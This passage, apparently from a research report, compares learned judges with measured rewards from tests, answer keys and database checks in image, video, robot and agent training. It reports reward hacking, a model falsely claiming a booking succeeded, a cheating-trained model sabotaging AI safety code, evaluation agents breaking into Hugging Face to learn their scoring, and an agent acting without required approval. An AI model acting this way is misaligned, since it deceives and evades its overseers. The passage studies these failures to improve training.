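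For the final comparison, the researchers shortened training to 128 rounds so that the two older methods would not reach their worst failures. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 comparisons in all. In every setting, they preferred the new method's videos to those from the untrained model and both older methods. Learned rewards can therefore improve a video generator as judged by people, but in these experiments the result depended heavily on what else limited how much training changed the generator.

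Ye and colleagues also trained an image generator to write legible text in its pictures. A text-recognition program read the lettering, and the reward depended on how well its reading matched the requested words, so this reward is close to a measured one. The last column gives each method's percentage of votes minus the new method's. ImageReward was not used in training.

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward score | Margin in human votes |
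|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.566 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| New method | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0 |

The older methods reached slightly higher accuracy by simplifying the scene around large, central captions. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model trained on a text-accuracy reward filled more and more of the picture with lettering until the rest of the scene collapsed.

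### When the generator can follow the judge's gradient

Some developers do differentiate the reward to find which small changes would raise the generator's score. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CoRe*, using the open video generator Wan2.1 and a judge that scores half-finished videos. Without any restraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by the 100th.

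Continued training on real videos slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Over 1,000 updates, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28, leaving many of the videos nearly still. Ye and colleagues' remedy was not enough here, perhaps because following the gradient leads to a judge's mistakes much faster.

Su and colleagues also trained the judge on the generator's latest videos, updating it ten times for every update of the generator. They included pairs of good and poor real videos, because a judge that only compared real videos with generated ones might learn to detect fakes instead of judging quality. The average of six automatic measures rose from 81.4 before training to 84.1 afterward, but the measure of image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4.

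### Why a robot needs a judge

A robot arm has sensors that report the angle of each joint, and usually a camera. If its task is to fold a towel, the joint angles can't show whether it succeeded, because the arm may make all the right movements without gripping the cloth. The camera's picture shows whether the towel is folded, but someone has to interpret it. For some tasks an engineer could add a sensor, such as one that measures how far a drawer is open, but that sensor would be no use for the next task.

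Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboReward* that robot rewards usually come either from people who label every attempt or from formulas that engineers write and adjust through long trial and error. These formulas are often brittle. The researchers instead trained a vision-language model to watch a video of an attempt and score the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

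The researchers chose to reward robots on a scale of progress after tests in simulation. Robots trained on a model's progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on a model's verdicts of success or failure did clearly worse.

Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so a judge trained on them learns little about failure. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller judge rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

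### A toy monkey and a drawer

The researchers tested their larger judge, with 8 billion parameters, on a real robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. The arm had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel in one task and pull open a drawer in the other. The researchers trained the arm by reinforcement learning with three different rewards, then ran 20 trials of each task. Each judge's error is its average distance from the correct score on 2,831 videos whose scores people had checked.

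| Reward | Judge's error, points | Monkey on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robotics | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels of success or failure | – | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials per task, the gap between RoboReward and the human labels could partly be chance, but the improvement over the starting policy is too large for that. A robot arm trained on the judge's scores learned to do a task it had almost always failed, even though the judge can't move an arm itself.

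The two AI judges differed by only a quarter of a point in average error, but the robots trained with them differed by 40 percentage points in success with the monkey. In the simulated tasks, too, more accurate judges produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. The judge's accuracy had seemed to matter less for chatbots trained on AI labels, since Google's much weaker PaLM 2 judge produced almost as good a summariser as its large one.

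Error also varies widely between tasks. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691, but its error was 1.39 points on videos of a two-armed robot reaching for or unfolding a towel.

A robot trained with a poor judge can also perform worse than one trained without a judge. *Large Reward Models* (2026) reports a test on two types of robot. They learned by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that a judge scored as progress. This method depends on the judge in a similar way to reinforcement learning, though it isn't reinforcement learning itself. Each figure comes from 60 trials.

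| Task | Plain imitation | General judge (Qwen3-VL) | Judge trained for robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Other researchers have had larger gains from reinforcement learning with a judge of progress. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. The researchers had specifically trained the judge to notice when a robot stalls or undoes its own progress.

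Most comparisons between learned and programmed rewards come from simulation. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a reward learned from a model's ratings beat a sparse reward on two household tasks, picking up an object and putting one down. The ratings probably helped by giving credit for steps towards the goal, as human comparisons had in the racing game Enduro. But in the simulated tests in *Large Reward Models*, the judge's scores did worse than rewards based on the simulator's exact data about the scene, which would not be available in a real kitchen.

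### Failures on a screen and failures on a table

The image and video generators failed in much the same ways as language models. Strong colour in a picture, roughly like length in an answer, often goes with quality until training exaggerates it. The label above the turtles resembles the simulated hand's apparent grasp in 2017, because both exploited an evaluator that could not properly check what it was supposed to judge.

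A trustworthy reference score is much easier to get with a real robot, because anyone in the room can see whether the drawer is open. Twenty trials were enough to show that the arm had learned almost nothing about the monkey from Gemini's scores. The success rates don't show why. Gemini's scores may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the arm may have learned a movement that Gemini overrated.

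Robots also practise slowly. Lee and colleagues trained their robot for 6,000 steps, or about 86 attempts if each ran to the 70-step limit. The picture of the wolves, by contrast, got worse only after more than 20,000 scored images. A robot that made as many attempts as an image generator might find more of its judge's mistakes.

RoboReward's scale rates only the final state, so a robot arm that wrenches a drawer open and damages the runners can still get a 5. The medical rubrics also left out things that matter, and a more accurate judge would not fix either omission.

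## The comparison case: rewards from tests, answer keys and databases

Anyone in the room with a real robot could check whether the drawer was open. A computer can by itself check a sum against an answer key, or a program by running tests on it. The failures of judged rewards support the old claim only if measured rewards like these do better. The best evidence that they do better comes from DeepSeek, ten months before the company trained a proof writer on a verifier's scores.

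### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and *Nature* later published the research. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without showing it any example answers. In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. A program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the result between the right tags. It checked final answers in mathematics against a key and code by running tests, without judging the reasoning itself.

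On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a number, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Both final scores are well above the average human contestant's. The model also learned to write much longer reasoning and go back over its own steps without being given examples of either.

DeepSeek only weakly limited how far the model could drift during training. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the frozen reference copy with the latest policy, so the penalty did not limit total drift over the whole run. A learned reward is unreliable for answers unlike its training data, so using one here would have been risky. An answer key doesn't have this weakness, because only the final answer is compared with it, however strange the text before that answer.

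Much of the model's ability still came from pretraining. Guo and colleagues say the model was pretrained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its reward didn't penalize either. For R1, DeepSeek added another measured reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language. This made the model's performance slightly worse, but the company kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

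### Four hundred steps of preference rewards

DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning problems because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy later exploited the small trained verifier after about 450 steps.

The company did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. For helpfulness, an earlier DeepSeek model compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers overall, and trained the reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. But it used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for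 longer could lead to reward hacking.

R1's scores after each stage suggest what the two kinds of reward contributed. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are chat benchmarks with AI judges.

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on measured rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| More imitation, including ordinary chat and writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
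| Reinforcement learning on both kinds of reward | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Measured rewards added 15 points in mathematics and almost nothing in chat. The final stage did the opposite, improving chat much more than mathematics. That stage also included measured rewards, so the gain in chat can't be credited entirely to the preference rewards, but measured rewards alone had done little for chat in the earlier stage. The gain may also partly overstate R1's improvement, because the model that labelled the 66,000 pairs used ArenaHard's own format for the judge's instructions. R1 had therefore trained on a standard close to the one ArenaHard uses to score answers.

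DeepSeek's experience strongly supports the third reading of the claim, that judged rewards fail when a policy optimises them hard. It doesn't support the first, since the company found 400 steps of training with preference rewards useful. Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to help machines surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively. They call writing an open challenge because nobody has a reliable reward for it. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of R1's training problems because they were too hard to check.

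### Database records as a reward for agents

A customer-service agent's work can be checked through the records it changes, even without an answer key. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a simulated business in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings, tickets or payments through a fixed set of tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state a correct run would have produced. If a customer asks for a quiet room, for example, the booking must show the request and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution. The agent may take the steps in any order.

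This check catches false reports of success. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval, and it learned to say it had booked a flight when the booking tool had failed. A reward based on the booking records would have been zero. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on ThinkingBox, reports that many failed runs end cleanly after valid changes to the database, so a grader that looked only at the final message or the tool calls would often pass them.

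Microsoft then used the check as a reward. In *ThinkingBox* (2026), Tuhin Kundu and Mirco Milletari describe a traveller who wants to swap a $1,450 hotel suite for a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it did not change the booking or the payments in any of 20 attempts. *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a write-up by the Korean PyTorch community PyTorchKR, adds the average success rate and the number of tasks the model could do at all.

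| 507 test tasks, 20 attempts at each | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in every attempt | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The first two rows are compatible, even though the second looks far more impressive. A model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing 20 attempts in a row, and one that succeeds 97% of the time has a 54% chance. The model became more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, as Stiennon and colleagues' summariser had with a judged reward. The last row shows that it did not learn to do more kinds of task.

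The choice of training tasks made this outcome likely. The researchers ran the untrained model on a pool of tasks and kept the 187 on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, since GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a task gets the same result. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft hasn't released those tasks. PyTorchKR also notes that the announcement calls the test out-of-distribution, while the code's documentation says the test tasks come from the same kinds of workflow as the training tasks. If the documentation is right, the result is less surprising, though still useful to a company that wants an agent to follow its policies.

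### Right result, wrong query

A wrong answer can pass a test or match a database record by accident. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn questions into SQL, the language in which programs query databases. In the usual setup, the model gets the reward if its query returns the same result as a reference query. Suppose a manager asks which customers have placed more than five orders, and the model's query finds those with at least five. If no customer in the training database has exactly five, both queries return the same list and the wrong one earns full reward.

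Another flaw, according to the researchers, is that a reward for the result ignores the background knowledge supplied with a question. They had experts verify the training set, and they reshaped the reward. A single model trained this way beat the human score of 92.96% on BIRD, a realistic benchmark for the task. Leading general models score in the mid-80s. A measured reward was enough to pass human performance, but only after experts had corrected the answers and the scoring.

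In earlier cases from image generation and programming, training went wrong even though the rewards were measured correctly. Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for producing large files, and it learned to produce noise. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass two easy tests with code that failed harder ones.

### What models learn when cheating pays

The published experiment in which a gamed reward did the widest damage used coding tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a model trained first on text about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then on real tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning, some of which it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of its broader behavior, which the reward did not cover. When researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research,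 it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The wider misbehaviour depended on how the training prompt described cheating. In another run, the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model cheated as much as before, but most of its misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared. The reward was the same in both runs, so it alone can't explain what the model learned. This fits Turner's view that the main danger of a training signal is the habits and values it instils.

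Models may also try to find out how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August after investigating that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Because this was an evaluation, no reward was changing the agents at the time. The behavior presumably came from earlier training in which scores had mattered, but METR's finding doesn't show whether those scores were measured or judged.

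Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on the simulated backflip, considers this a general problem. Forbes Australia's November 2026 report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His forecast goes well beyond what these experiments measured, but the reasoning behind it applies as much to unit tests as to the human comparisons he helped introduce.

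### Coverage and cost

Measured rewards cover much less of what people want done. Paper Instruments, a company that trains models for office work, points out in *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) that a unit test can't check a due-diligence memo or a chronology for a lawsuit. The company wrote many such tasks, each with its own way of scoring, and used them to train an open model with reinforcement learning. The model's average score on six benchmarks of professional work rose by 4.1 points.

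Some tasks lie in between. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter judge that scores free-form answers in several fields and can give partial credit. It reports that models trained on these scores generalised better than models trained on strict right-or-wrong rules. A rule that compares strings may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, so a judge can be more accurate even where an answer key exists.

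Laboratory measurements can also require interpretation. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Working out what it had made meant interpreting instrument readings, and other scientists later questioned whether it had identified the compounds correctly.

Measured rewards usually take little compute, but setting them up takes a lot of work. DeepSeek had to construct its own tests for 7,655 contest problems because the originals weren't public. It had a model write programs to generate candidate tests, then used correct solutions to remove the invalid ones and kept those that caught wrong solutions. Each ThinkingBox task needs starting records, a simulated customer and a set of checks. Computing the reward can also be slow. Software engineering tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning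 on such tasks, and R1 improved little on them. A developer using an AI judge can start with a prompt, but must then run the judge on every answer.

### How the errors grow

A test's errors are easier to find and repair than a judge's. A programmer who learns that a wrong program passes can rule it out for good by adding a test it fails. Clearer instructions don't reliably fix a judge, since Mahmoud and colleagues' judges accepted half-met criteria despite being told not to.

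The scale of the reward also matters. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time and a wrong program that passes the tests 1% of the time. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0. Under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, the probabilities of both kinds of passing program grow by the same factor. Correct programs therefore outnumber the false passes 30 to 1 however hard the developer optimises, and with enough optimisation they make up 97% of all programs.

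If a judge gives correct programs 0.9 and the flawed ones 1.0, perhaps because the flawed ones have neater comments, the ratio of flawed to correct programs grows by a factor of exp(0.1/β). With β at 0.01, that factor is about 22,000, and 99.9% of the programs end up flawed.

This advantage comes from the pass-or-fail scale, not from measurement itself. A measured reward with no upper limit, such as file size, lacks it, while a judge that only answers yes or no would have it as long as its answers didn't favour the flawed programs.

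Pass-or-fail tests stop protecting against cheating on problems that the model can hardly solve. If it writes a correct program 0.1% of the time and a false pass, an incorrect program that passes the tests, 1% of the time, hard optimisation makes 91% of its programs false passes. Real training may be worse than the formula suggests, because a single trick can work on thousands of problems, while each problem needs its own correct solution. Developers who make tasks harder to keep a model learning therefore raise the share of reward that comes from cheating, unless they also improve the tests.

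So far, judged rewards have usually stopped helping sooner than rewards from tests, answer keys and databases. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on its answer keys, while the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge was at its best around step 250, according to their panel. The models, tasks and batch sizes were very different, so the ratio between those numbers means little. The policy also held up much longer when trained with their strong judge.

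### Judges that look up evidence

Many tasks have some parts a program can check and others it can't, so developers combine program checks with AI judges. For example, when a customer asks for a quiet room, the ThinkingBox agent has to say that one may not be available, but it can use any wording. No database field records this, so Microsoft has an AI judge check only whether the response says the preference is subject to availability, and uses the database records to check everything else. A run that leaves the wrong records fails even if the judge mistakenly passes the response.

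Microsoft Research uses a similar safeguard in Argos, which supplies rewards for models that reason about images and video. Argos checks whether the final answer is correct, whether the objects and events the model mentions appear where and when it says they do, and whether the reasoning fits both. It counts the reasoning checks mainly when the answer is correct, so good-looking reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer.

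A judge can also do its own checking. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a judge called Sauron for agents that handle someone's personal affairs. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies only that it has updated the report. Sauron grades the work against a rubric in four steps:

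1. A small model groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence.
2. An investigator looks up the relevant parts of the final files and of the log of the agent's actions, and makes specific claims about them.
3. A verifier compares each claim with its source. A program checks exact values, and a separate model that sees only the claim and the cited passage checks the rest.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict, which stands only if verified claims support it. A criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet.

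In the example, the saved report put the Amazon spending at $1,147, but the log showed that the agent had retrieved $1,832.48. A judge that read only the agent's reply could not have detected the mismatch.

The researchers tested Sauron and four other judges on 100 runs in which people had labelled 2,586 criteria. All five used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On F1, which here penalises both missed failures and false alarms, Sauron scored 0.96 and the next best judge 0.92, while a judge that read only the agent's response scored 0.65. The researchers also planted faults in other runs, including made-up claims and attempts to game the grading. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. The other judges did worse even when given the complete log, so access to the evidence doesn't fully explain Sauron's lead.

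Sauron graded all these runs after they were finished, and no policy trained against its verdicts. It missed about 3% of the unmet criteria, or about 23 of roughly 780. A policy in training might learn to produce more of whatever those 23 had in common, as policies did with the medical judges' mistakes. Cost is a more immediate obstacle, because grading the 100 runs cost $298, or about $3 each. A single training step with 512 attempts, the size of R1-Zero's, would therefore cost about $1,500. A developer might do better to train with a cheaper judge and have Sauron recheck a sample of that judge's verdicts.
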